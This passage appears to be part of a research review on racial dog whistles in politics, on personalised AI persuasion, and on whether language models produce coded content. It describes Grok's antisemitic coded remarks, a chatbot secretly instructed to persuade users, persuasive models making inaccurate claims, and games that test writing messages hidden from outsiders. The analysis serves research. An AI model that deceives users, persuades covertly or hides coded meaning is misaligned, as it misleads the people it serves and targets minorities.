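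After the civil rights movement, white American audiences came to reject openly racist appeals, at least in public. Anspach recounts in *Trumping the Equality Norm* (2021) that politicians who had defended segregation began to stress subjects related to race, such as states' rights. Tali Mendelberg built a theory on this change in *The Race Card* (2001). She argued that many white Americans resent black people but also believe in racial equality. If they notice that a message is about race, they reject it because of their belief in equality. If race stays in the background, their resentment can affect their judgement without their realising it.

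Mendelberg, in *Racial Priming Revived*, calls a message *explicit* if it uses racial nouns or adjectives, such as "blacks", to express hostility or a stereotype. An *implicit* message has similar content but replaces these words with a photograph or a phrase like "inner city". Implicit messages are Saul's covert kind of dog whistle, while the hymn phrase that Pentecostals recognised is closer to her overt kind. *Coded Appeals and Political Gains* (*Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, 2024) studies how racial dog whistles of the overt kind affect support for politicians.

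Researchers who test Mendelberg's theory usually look for *racial priming*, which is an increase in the influence of racial attitudes on some other opinion. They first measure *racial resentment* by asking people how far they agree with statements such as that black people would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. They then show different people different messages and ask everyone about, say, welfare. For each message they fit a line:

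opinion = a + b × resentment

Here a is the opinion of someone with no measured resentment, and b is the slope, which is the difference in opinion between the least and most resentful people when resentment runs from 0 to 1. If b is larger after the coded message than after a neutral one, the coded message has primed racial attitudes.

A message can prime resentment without shifting average opinion. Suppose it makes the most resentful viewers 10 points more hostile to welfare and the least resentful 10 points less hostile. The slope relating resentment to hostility becomes much steeper, but the average may not change. A politician who needs a majority cares about the average, while one trying to pull a particular group away from an opponent may care more about the slope.

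### Tests of coded words and pictures

In a telephone survey in 2000 and 2001, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked 290 white adults across the United States whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. Half of them heard the same question with "violent inner-city criminals" in place of "violent criminals". According to Mendelberg, racial attitudes influenced the answers only among people who heard "inner-city". In that group, racial attitudes predicted opinion better than party, ideology or fear of crime did.

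During the 2000 presidential campaign, Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White made a 30-second advertisement in which George W. Bush promised to cut "wasteful government programs", and paired the same words with different images for different viewers. Racial resentment had no significant effect on the vote choices of people who saw no advertisement, but it had an effect of 62 points among people who saw images of black people alongside the criticism of spending. These viewers were also quicker afterwards to recognise words to do with race, such as "black", which suggests that race was on their minds even though the advertisement had not mentioned it. Showing black people in a favourable light removed the effect of racial attitudes.

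*When Race Matters and When It Doesn't* (White, 2007) returned to verbal appeals and included black participants, whom most earlier studies had left out. Just before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, 101 white and 133 black people in Michigan and Louisiana read news articles. In most versions, two fictional congressmen from Ohio argued about the war. The Republican always made the same case for it, but the Democrat gave one of three reasons for opposing it: that the soldiers at risk were mostly from poor, black and Hispanic families, that the country should be fighting poverty, layoffs and a lack of affordable housing at home, or that the war lacked United Nations support. A control group read about floppy disks.

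The slopes in the table show how white readers' support for the war varied with their coldness towards black people, and how black readers' support varied with their belief that their own fortunes were tied to those of black people in general.

| What people read | White readers: coldness towards black people | Black readers: sense of shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| An article on floppy disks | −0.20 | −0.07 |
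| Harm to black and minority soldiers (explicit) | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| Neglect of problems at home (implicit) | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| Lack of United Nations support (no racial cue) | −0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the implicit argument tied white readers' support for the war to their racial attitudes in the way Mendelberg's theory predicts. Among black readers, only the explicit argument had a comparable effect, and those with the strongest sense of shared fate supported the war about half as much as those with none. White's explanation is that black people have no reason to reject an open appeal to their group's interests, since supporting it does not conflict with a belief in equality.

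The figure of 0.80 comes from 24 people. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate might be off, is 0.22, so the true slope could plausibly lie between about 0.4 and 1.2, though a slope above 1 would go past the end of the scale. General conservatism also predicted white readers' support for the war only in this version, so the congressman's list of social programmes may have reminded them of their politics as well as of race. He was arguing against the war, and his language, which researchers classify as coded, moved resentful white readers away from his position.

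White's second experiment bears more directly on the argument over whether a near-synonym of a coded phrase has the same effect. In it, 181 white and 160 black people in Texas and Louisiana read that cuts to food stamps would hurt either "inner-city", "poor", "working American" or black and Hispanic families. Mendelberg reports that racial attitudes shaped white readers' opinions only when they read "inner-city". This fits McCready's observation that "assistance to the poor" does not have the effect of "welfare". It is harder to reconcile with the Iraq experiment, where mentioning poverty and housing was enough to make racial attitudes matter. Perhaps white readers already connected food stamps with race, so "poor" added nothing, while almost nobody had connected Iraq with race.

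Black readers also reacted badly to "inner city". The researcher, White, had suspected that they might distance themselves from stigmatized parts of the black community. The phrase therefore had a racial meaning for black readers as well as for people who resent them.

### The study that found nothing

Huber and Lapinski (2006), in *The "Race Card" Revisited*, ran two experiments with more than 6,300 respondents, far more than anyone before them. Participants watched anti-welfare advertisements at home. The implicit version showed a black woman on welfare, and the explicit version added that too many recipients, "especially blacks", took advantage of taxpayers. Other versions showed a white woman or dealt with an unrelated subject. People tended to reject the explicit appeal outright, as Mendelberg had predicted. But the implicit appeal primed racial resentment no better than the explicit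 one, and in the study's main comparison no racial message had a statistically significant effect.

Mendelberg replied in 2008 that this result conflicted with 17 public opinion experiments involving more than 5,000 people, and she looked for flaws in the new study that could explain the conflict. One is that many participants may never have seen Huber and Lapinski's advertisement, which was shown through WebTV, a device for using the internet on a television. In an earlier study with the same procedures, technical problems prevented 4,614 of 7,464 people (62 per cent) from seeing the advertisement. The hymn experiment used the same survey company and also lost many participants to technical problems, but it kept only those who could see and hear the video.

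Even if 62 per cent of participants saw no advertisement, Huber and Lapinski's study should have been more likely than a typical earlier study to detect an effect of the size those studies reported. The measured effect would be about 38 per cent of its true size. But the sample was 22 times as large as that of the median study on Mendelberg's list, which had 289 participants. Other things being equal, that reduces random error to a little over a fifth of the median study's.

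Her other main objection, which is stronger, is that Huber and Lapinski asked their questions about race immediately before showing participants an advertisement. Answering these questions could have brought racial attitudes to mind for everyone, including those who then saw the neutral advertisement, so that the coded one had no further effect. This would hide the coded advertisement's usual effect however many people took part.

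Huber and Lapinski knowingly accepted this risk to avoid another, which is that the message may change people's answers if researchers ask about race afterward. White took this second risk by measuring racial attitudes after people had read his articles. In the largest experiment on Mendelberg's list, Franklin Gilliam and Shanto Iyengar found that a picture of a black suspect in a crime story raised racial resentment. The better design is to measure resentment well before people see the message.

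Huber and Lapinski also tried to check whether viewers had noticed the difference between the advertisements, by asking if it was good for democracy that groups run ads like these. Answers about the implicit and explicit versions differed by only 6 or 7 percentage points. Mendelberg took this as a sign that viewers could hardly tell the versions apart. The question is so vague that viewers could also have seen a difference and still answered similarly.

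Huber and Lapinski replied that these concerns were unfounded and that the earlier experiments had serious flaws. In her second answer, *Racial Priming Issues in Research Design and Interpretation*, Mendelberg listed what she thought both sides agreed on: racial attitudes shape opinions on policy, messages can prime those attitudes, and implicit messages do so. The main remaining dispute is about explicit messages. The Society Pages, a sociology site, highlighted Huber and Lapinski's conclusion that less educated people do not have the egalitarian reaction that is supposed to make open appeals fail. Mendelberg pointed out that the priming they found in this group was not statistically significant.

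Her list of 17 studies is good evidence that racial cues of some kind affect white Americans' opinions, because the studies used different methods and found the same general pattern. It is weaker evidence about coded language, because only four of the studies tested words without pictures, and those four had about 1,000 participants in total. Small studies can also agree partly because journals are less likely to publish the ones that find no effect.

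Gilliam and Iyengar's experiment also shows that a neutral comparison text is hard to write. Nearly half of the people who saw their crime story without any picture later remembered seeing a black suspect, and they reacted much like people who had actually seen one. If an evaluator removes a coded phrase from a message about crime, readers may supply the stereotype themselves, which would make the phrase look weaker than it is.

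### The resentful liberals

Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer measured racial resentment about two weeks before showing anyone a message, which avoids the question-order problem. They then divided more than 800 white Americans into three groups (Brown University, 2019). One group read a statement by Ronald Reagan about welfare, "inner cities" and absent fathers. Another read an openly racist statement about food stamps from the American Freedom Party, and a control group read a senator's complaint about "global warming alarmists". None of the groups knew who had written their statement.

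The coded statement reduced support for welfare mainly among white liberals with high racial resentment, which the researchers had not expected. Conservatives, who were less supportive to begin with, did not become less supportive after either the coded or the racist statement. In a second experiment, the statements attacked gun access laws instead of welfare, and racially resentful liberals who read the coded version were more likely to want restrictions on gun ownership.

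Wetts wrote in Talking Points Memo that the result needed further study because she and Willer had not predicted it. Her tentative explanation is that conservatives already hear so much about poverty and crime in these terms that one more statement makes no difference. If so, the experiment measures the effect of one more exposure and is weak evidence about the effect of years of such talk. She also stressed that most liberals have low resentment and that most liberals in the study were not swayed.

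The welfare experiment has a weakness that White's does not. Reagan's statement is an argument against welfare, and the control statement is about the climate. Resentful liberals may have been responding to the argument rather than to the racial code in it. A control statement that made the same argument without "inner cities" and the other racial associations would have separated the two.

Wetts and Willer also used national election surveys to model vote switching. They estimated that the most racially resentful white liberals were more likely than not to have switched from Barack Obama in 2012 to Donald Trump in 2016. Racially resentful liberals make up about 3 per cent of the population, so even a strong effect on them would barely show in a national average, though it could decide a close election. As Wetts acknowledged, the surveys cannot show that Trump's language caused the switch.

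### Hearing race in a complaint about religion

In February 2024 Trump promised a group of religious broadcasters that he would create a task force against "anti-Christian bias". Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere had been investigating whether white Christians take such claims as a sign of support for white people. The University of Washington's *Q&A* (2024) treats "anti-Christian bias" as a possible code. Many black Americans are also Christians, so researchers can compare two audiences who both belong to the group the speaker names.

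*White by Another Name?* reports four preregistered experiments with 4,307 Christian adults in the United States. In the first two, reading about bias against Christians led white Christians, but not Black Christians, to think there was more bias against white people.

In the third experiment, white Christians thought a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias cared more about anti-white bias, and would fight harder for white people, than a politician in a control version. They also found him less offensive than one who complained about anti-white bias directly. In the fourth experiment, black Christians were also less offended by the religious complaint than by the racial one, but still thought the politician was unlikely to fight for black people. *Studies Show Claims of Anti-Christian Bias May Be About Race*, an essay by the researchers in the Mississippi Free Press, adds that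 these effects did not depend on whether participants thought the politician was conservative or liberal.

These are the largest preregistered experiments on a coded political claim discussed here, and the researchers asked people directly what they thought the politician stood for. The results fit the persona account well, since the listeners' picture of the speaker changed. They don't show that anyone would vote differently, or whether the politician meant to send the signal. The researchers say the signal can work whether or not it is intended.

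In an experiment reported in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang found that attacks on elites could stir up hostility towards minorities. They attribute this to politicians' habit of combining such attacks with ethnic nationalism, rather than to an existing link in people's minds between anti-elite and anti-minority attitudes. If they are right, past use can give an ordinary theme a coded meaning, which an evaluator with a list of suspicious words would miss.

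### Whether politicians still need the code

According to Mendelberg's theory, the American Freedom Party's statement should have failed to persuade people. Wetts told Talking Points Memo that participants overwhelmingly agreed it was offensive. The resentful liberals still turned against welfare after reading it, though the Brown University account describes their reaction as weaker than the reaction to Reagan's words. People can evidently be influenced by a message they call offensive.

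Earlier research found that white Americans no longer reject openly racist appeals as they once did. In *When are Explicit Racial Appeals Accepted?*, Christiani (2021) tests whether a feeling that their group's status is under threat explains why they accept such appeals at some times and not at others. She used a two-wave survey that varied how threatened participants felt, then showed them an openly racist political message. If threat is the reason, some white Americans still penalize open racism, depending partly on how secure they feel.

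Outside survey experiments, *Whistle the Racist Dogs*, by Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf, analysed nearly 12 million traffic stops and found that police were 5.1 per cent more likely to stop a black driver after a Trump rally in 2015 or 2016. The increase lasted up to 50 days and was larger among racially biased officers. Changes in how people drove did not explain it. This is rare evidence that a campaign changed behaviour, but the rallies used both coded and open language, so the study cannot show which kind was responsible.

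Mendelberg's theory also implies that critics can disarm a coded appeal by saying that it is about race, as Jesse Jackson seems to have done with the Horton advertisement. *Rendering the Implicit Explicit* (2016) tested this by showing people Mitt Romney's 2012 television advertisement on welfare. They then read an article by a fictional member of Congress who argued either that the advertisement was racist or that it had no racial undertones. The results matched Mendelberg's prediction. *Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) found only mixed evidence for it in two other experiments. A candidate under attack did better by giving a credible justification for whatever the appeal had criticised.

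*The "Racist Card"*, an August 2026 conference paper, reports that more recent tests have failed to support the theory. Most scholars have blamed a weakening of the norm of equality, but the paper argues that accusations of racism have lost their political power. A weaker norm would give speakers less need for coded language. If only the accusations have weakened, the norm may still deter open racism, and speakers who use coded language have less to fear from being found out.

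The penalty for speaking openly can differ between audiences and between decades. The general public's dislike of Reynolds's open religious appeal in 2006 is one measurement of that penalty and, like the others, it may not hold in other years.

### Who hears the code

The political scientist who ran the hymn experiment observed in 2020 that opponents may hear a code that supporters do not. The experiments on anti-Christian bias may offer an example. According to the University of Washington, black Christians thought that a politician upset about such bias was less likely to fight for black people. White Christians did not draw this conclusion and saw the politician as an ally.

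If Mendelberg's theory is right that a racial cue works best on people who do not notice it, the people most able to explain the cue will often be those it does not persuade. An evaluator who asks readers whether a text contains a racial code may therefore get the clearest answers from the text's critics. Supporters' failure to report a code would not prove that the critics imagined it.

The strongest evidence concerns how coded appeals affect listeners' opinions of a speaker. Pentecostals who knew the hymn formed a better impression of Reynolds, and white Christians took a complaint about religion as a sign of loyalty to white people. There is also good evidence, mostly from studies that used pictures, that racial cues can make white Americans' racial attitudes count for more. It is unclear whether coded words do this better than open ones, and there is little evidence that they change votes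 in any audience. All of these experiments used American participants and human-written messages.

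## Whether tailoring messages to each audience persuades more

In the hymn experiment, openly religious language reduced the general public's support for the fictional candidate Mike Reynolds, and a coded phrase avoided much of that loss. Sending a separate letter to Pentecostals would also have avoided it. People once had to write each such letter, but a language model can now write a different one for each voter at almost no cost. This could help the sender because people respond better to a text written for them, or only because people who would dislike the text never receive it. Experiments on AI have mostly measured the first effect. The clearest evidence on the second comes from a survey about an ordinary politician.

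### What a misdirected appeal costs

For *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011), Hersh and Schaffner described a congressional candidate named Williams to 2,500 Americans in October 2010. They randomly called him a Democrat or a Republican, and said he had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Respondents rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100. The middle class served as the baseline because most Americans consider themselves part of it.

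Williams received an average rating near 50 when he made a vow to the middle class, whichever party he belonged to, and usually about 30 when he made a vow to one of the narrower groups. Union members and Latinos did not reliably prefer a vow to their own group. But each made up only about 7 per cent of the sample, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Born-again Christians became over 20 points more likely to support a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives, but no more likely to support a Democrat who made the same promise.

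The regression behind these results gives a rough estimate of how much the Republican gains by showing the religious vow only to born-again Christians. Compared with the vow to the middle class, the religious vow raised his rating by about 23 points among born-again Christians, who were 32 per cent of the sample, and lowered it by about 30 among everyone else. If everyone hears the religious vow, his average rating falls by about 13 points (0.32 × 23 − 0.68 × 30). If only born-again Christians hear it and everyone else hears the vow to the middle class, his average rises by about 7. The religious letter helps him on balance only if at least 57 per cent of its readers are born-again Christians, so his mailing list can contain some mistakes.

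These figures leave out the third of respondents who answered "not sure". The published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013), concludes that voters who receive an appeal meant for someone else penalise the candidate enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

### How much a model gains from knowing its reader

The largest test of AI personalisation is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final agreement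 and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. They also trained models on successful conversations, together with participants' opinions and nine facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave the same personal information to a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of several possible replies will change the participant's mind most.

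| Change | Added persuasion, in points | Persuasion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising, average of all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Prompting the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Using a newer release of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 | 8.6 |
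| Training with ten times the computing power (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |

Personalisation plausibly adds between 0.22 and 0.64 points on average, and no personalisation method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Post-training and prompting could add several times as much, though for commercial models the researchers' own reward model added little more than personalisation did.

The most persuasive models made many claims in their replies. Across the experimental conditions, each extra checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, so knowing the participant added about as much as one or two more claims. The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers prompted the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive,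 which suggests that the errors were a side effect of producing so many claims. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of claims inaccurate.

The advantage of the facts-and-evidence prompt may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same prompt on newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models substantially less persuasive.

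Even the unpersonalised conversations in the *Science* experiments varied between participants, because a model can answer a participant's objections without knowing her age or party. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds to a conversation. A campaign letter cannot react to its reader, so it might gain more from personal details. Argyle (2025) and her colleagues used a language model to deliver variations of an argument in a consistent style. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports that nearly 3,700 Americans took part. Some read a paragraph written for anyone who disagreed, and others read one that the model had written using their demographic details. The personalised paragraph was no more persuasive. A check of the texts found the same core arguments in both, so the personal details had changed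 only the presentation.

Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and his co-authors interpret their small effect as a sign that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. A later experiment is consistent with this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined. The advantage over the debaters disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Giving people more information seems to persuade nearly everyone, though the AI could still have given each group different information.

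### Why some studies find larger gains

Evidence on personalised AI persuasion is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. The studies that report larger gains often do not compare the personalised message with a good generic message from the same model.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and Gallotti (2025) had 900 participants debate either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information and differed from human opponents in persuasiveness, it was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. The true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 72 per cent. The study also reports the result as an 81.2 per cent increase in the odds of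 greater agreement, which is equivalent because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4 per cent. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* misreports the figure as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive" than people.

Gizmodo also reports that GPT-4 without the personal information did no better than human debaters. This doesn't establish that the information accounts for the whole advantage, because the headline result compares personalised GPT-4 with people. The two versions of GPT-4 could be almost equally persuasive even if one clearly beat people and the other fell just short of doing so.

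In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues compared readers whose personality matched an advertisement with readers whose did not. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness to new ideas or high in neuroticism. Readers high in openness rated the advertisement aimed at them 4.14 out of 5, and other readers rated it 3.71. Matching did not raise ratings for the neuroticism advertisement. The experiment had no generic advertisement for comparison, so it cannot show whether tailoring made the advertisement more appealing to matched readers or less appealing to the others. People high in openness may also rate any phone advertisement more highly. Participants chose the personalised AI advertisements about as often as the human-written ones, 51.1 to 48.9 per cent. In a second experiment, whose advertisements did not target personality,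 participants chose the AI advertisements 59.1 per cent of the time.

The measured benefit of tailoring a message depends on what it is compared with. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed each participant six short charity appeals, written by people or by GPT-4.5. Some were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were meant for a person with the opposite profile. In the second of two experiments, readers rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's generic appeals at 4.94 out of 7, its matched appeals at 4.93 and its mismatched appeals at 4.55. A researcher who compared only the matched and mismatched appeals would report a gain of 0.38 from personalisation, but the whole difference is a penalty for mismatching, since matched appeals did no better than generic ones. That penalty resembles the one Hersh and Schaffner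 found for politicians. It is probably larger than a real sender would usually face, because few senders are wrong about every one of a reader's characteristics.

In the same experiment, however, participants donated more to matched appeals. They gave an average of 13.7 per cent of a ten-cent bonus to each matched appeal, 11.1 per cent to each generic one and 11.0 per cent to each mismatched one, counting human and AI appeals together. The first experiment, with 658 people, had found no gain in donations from matching. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Tappin, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no sign of a correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A small effect of personalisation on opinions therefore does not rule out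 a larger one on donations or votes.

Physiological data might also help more than demographic details. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues gave a chatbot measurements of a participant's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. Twenty-four people each had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all the conversations, including those after the researchers disclosed the sensing, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the measurements. The plausible range for that difference is 0.06 to 1.07 points, so it could be very small.

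The chatbot that received the measurements was also told to work out the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. As a result, fewer of its replies contained a question mark (68 per cent, compared with 92), so it probably asked fewer questions. Perhaps a more assertive chatbot is more persuasive whether or not it interprets the measurements correctly. Giving the chatbot another person's measurements, with the same instructions, would have tested this.

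More information can also make a message worse. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 ways of generating replies to abusive posts on Reddit. Giving the model the preceding conversation and the user's earlier comments made its replies seem more persuasive, but several other ways of adapting the replies made readers judge them lower in quality.

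### Eight weeks of undisclosed persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or have a conversation about a chosen topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a general-purpose chatbot that people could use as they liked. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

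For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Participants had agreed that they might see persuasive material but did not know about the hidden instructions.

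The chatbot had few opportunities to discuss basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's screen, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

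Hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The plausible range for the hidden effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The experiment therefore showed fairly precisely that eight weeks of hidden persuasion had less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, though it did not rule out a small effect. The estimate for a yes-or-no vote is less precise. The researchers put the hidden effect at 1 percentage point, but the range extends to 3.7, which would matter a great deal in a close referendum.

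Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Even if the whole effect came from people who received the chatbot's arguments, it would be only about 0.068 standard deviations for them. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many of these arguments as people whose conversations offered few, but did not change their minds more. The hidden passages were also short. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly. Even this restrained approach made users slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

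The experiment shows that a large effect in a survey may shrink when people choose what to talk about. It does not measure the benefit of personalisation, because it had no group in which everyone received the same hidden argument, whatever their views. Long use of a personalised assistant could still change how people treat it. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice over five days, and found that personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information.

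### Different arguments and incompatible promises

A candidate can tailor his argument for a new railway by telling commuters that it will save them time and environmentalists that it will cut emissions. Both claims may be true. But if he tells homeowners that he will stop a housing development and tells renters that he will approve it, he has made incompatible promises, and his success depends on the two groups not comparing the messages they received.

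The AI experiments on personalisation tested tailored arguments rather than contradictory promises. Typically, a model argued for a fixed position, with or without information about the participant. Hersh and Schaffner tested promises, but these were vague enough to be compatible, since a politician can work hard for both unions and religious conservatives, and no respondent learned of a second promise. Their results suggest that the choice of whom to promise something can matter a good deal, at least for a Republican addressing born-again Christians. The *Science* experiments suggest that adjusting an argument to its reader usually matters little.

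Velez and his co-authors came closer to outright contradiction, using the same chatbot to argue for basic income with 519 people and against it with 903. But they were studying persuasion, not the use of contradiction to build a coalition, and the chatbot made no promises. None of these experiments measured how much support a sender gains by making incompatible promises to different audiences, or loses when the audiences find out.

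Tailored arguments may also be hard to spot. Francesco Salvi told PsyPost (*Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*) that his team found no linguistic "fingerprints" of personalisation in GPT-4's arguments. An evaluator who compares two messages for tone could miss such tailoring.

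## Whether language models write coded content

A language model could write a coded message in three ways. The prompt may already contain a coded phrase, which the model repeats or builds on. A user may ask the model to compose a double-coded message. Or the model may use coded phrases without being asked, because training rewarded it for winning an audience's approval and those phrases win it. There is some research on each, but the largest test that uses real dog whistles puts them in the prompt.

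### Continuing a code from the prompt

*Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DogBench, a test built from 50 request templates, each with a blank. The templates ask for texts such as a speech, an editorial, a joke or a short story, and many ask the model to support or oppose whatever fills the blank. The researchers filled the blanks with 223 dog whistles from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, making 11,150 coded prompts. For comparison, they put 118 openly offensive terms into the same templates, making 5,900 toxic prompts.

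Ten models answered: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight models with downloadable weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the ten models.

| Type of request | Coded term | Openly offensive term |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 16.70 | 3.83 |
| Humour | 21.54 | 9.62 |
| Role play | 17.80 | 2.37 |
| Story | 14.72 | 1.95 |
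| Opinion | 11.75 | 0.90 |
| Supports the term | 21.25 | 4.12 |
| Neutral | 15.29 | 3.88 |
| Opposes the term | 13.50 | 3.41 |

Every model gave more harmful answers to coded terms. Liu and colleagues think this is because safety training focuses on openly offensive language, so a slur triggers a refusal but a dog whistle does not. They suggest that humour adds to the problem because a joke can make a harmful idea seem like harmless fun.

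The fourfold gap depends partly on how the researchers scored the answers. For openly offensive terms, their published scale counts only explicit harm. For coded terms, it also counts answers that look harmless until a reader applies the hidden meaning. In the one model whose scores the researchers break down, Llama-3.1-8B, 16.45 per cent of answers to coded prompts were implicitly harmful and only 0.33 per cent were explicitly harmful. With openly offensive prompts, 5.80 per cent were harmful. Counting only explicit harm would probably reverse the gap for this model. The comparison is not exact, because the judge's instructions for offensive terms were looser than the published scale and also covered text that "normalizes" harmful attitudes.

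The judge also received the hidden meaning of each coded term, but nothing equivalent for the offensive ones. The list of dog whistles includes ordinary phrases such as "school choice", "property rights" and "cut taxes". The judge could therefore score a conventional editorial in favour of school choice as harmful because it had been told the phrase's racial meaning, even if nothing else in the editorial pointed to race. Adding ordinary phrases with invented hidden meanings to the test would have shown how often this happens.

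The rows for supporting and opposing a term are also hard to interpret, because each averages over two kinds of term. Supporting "race realism" is harmful, but "international bankers" is an antisemitic code, so the harm comes from attacking them. This may be why requests to oppose a coded term still produced harmful answers 13.5 per cent of the time.

People who checked a random sample of 500 answers agreed with the judge on 92.6 per cent. This suggests that the judge applied its rules much as a person would, but not that the rules treat the two sets of prompts alike. The 7.4 per cent disagreement rate is also large compared with the harm rate of 16.7 per cent. Even if all 500 answers had come from coded prompts and every disagreement had been a false alarm, the true harm rate would be about 9 per cent, which is more than twice the rate for offensive terms. Mistakes by the judge are therefore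 unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A model can also repeat a code without recognising it. On some French forums, people sarcastically write "Suédois" (Swedes) to mean people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini explained a remark about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" as a simple comparison of prices. If such a model used the word in a reply, forum members could still recognise the coded meaning, just as anti-abortion voters would when Saul's imaginary candidate copies a line about *Dred Scott*.

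DogBench can't distinguish models that miss a code from models that go along with it. In one template, the researchers asked for a term's implicit meaning, but they scored the answers for harm, not accuracy. They suspect that larger models do worse because they understand the codes better. The evidence for this is thin. The harm rate was 19.75 per cent for the larger Llama model against 16.78 for the smaller, and 15.99 against 15.09 for two Qwen models.

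A chatbot in public use has also produced coded language. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, drew attention to the surname of a woman it identified as "Steinberg" and added "Every damn time, as they say", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The phrase is close to "every single time", which is on DogBench's list. When users asked what it meant, Grok called it a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about Jewish surnames in left-wing activism, CBS News reported. Grok could therefore explain the code, unlike GPT-4o-mini with the Swedes. This doesn't prove that the meaning influenced its choice of words, since a model can also work out an explanation afterwards.

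The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the Grok account about the cause. It describes experiments on the chatbot's standing instructions, including tests that removed one part at a time. The statement blames instructions to be engaging and to match the tone and context of a user's post, which led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. By that account, Grok was continuing a code, or at least an attitude, that users had supplied. But Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, who said that Grok had used the phrase hundreds of times and that this was not new. If he is right, the instructions probably strengthened a habit the model already had.

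### Writing for two audiences on request

To compose a new double-coded message, a model has to estimate what insiders will understand and what outsiders could work out. Researchers have tested this ability with party games in which a player gives a hint that some players should understand and others should not.

In *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026), the model receives a list of about a dozen words, one of which is secret, and writes a very short message. An informed reader, who knows the secret word, has to pick out the model's message from five decoys. An uninformed reader sees only the list and the message, and has to guess the word. If the secret is "hat", the message "rabbit" works well, because someone with hats in mind will think of a magician.

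*Utility* measures how much better than chance the informed reader does, and *leakage* measures the same for the uninformed reader. Both run from 0 to 1, and each message scores

utility × (1 − leakage)

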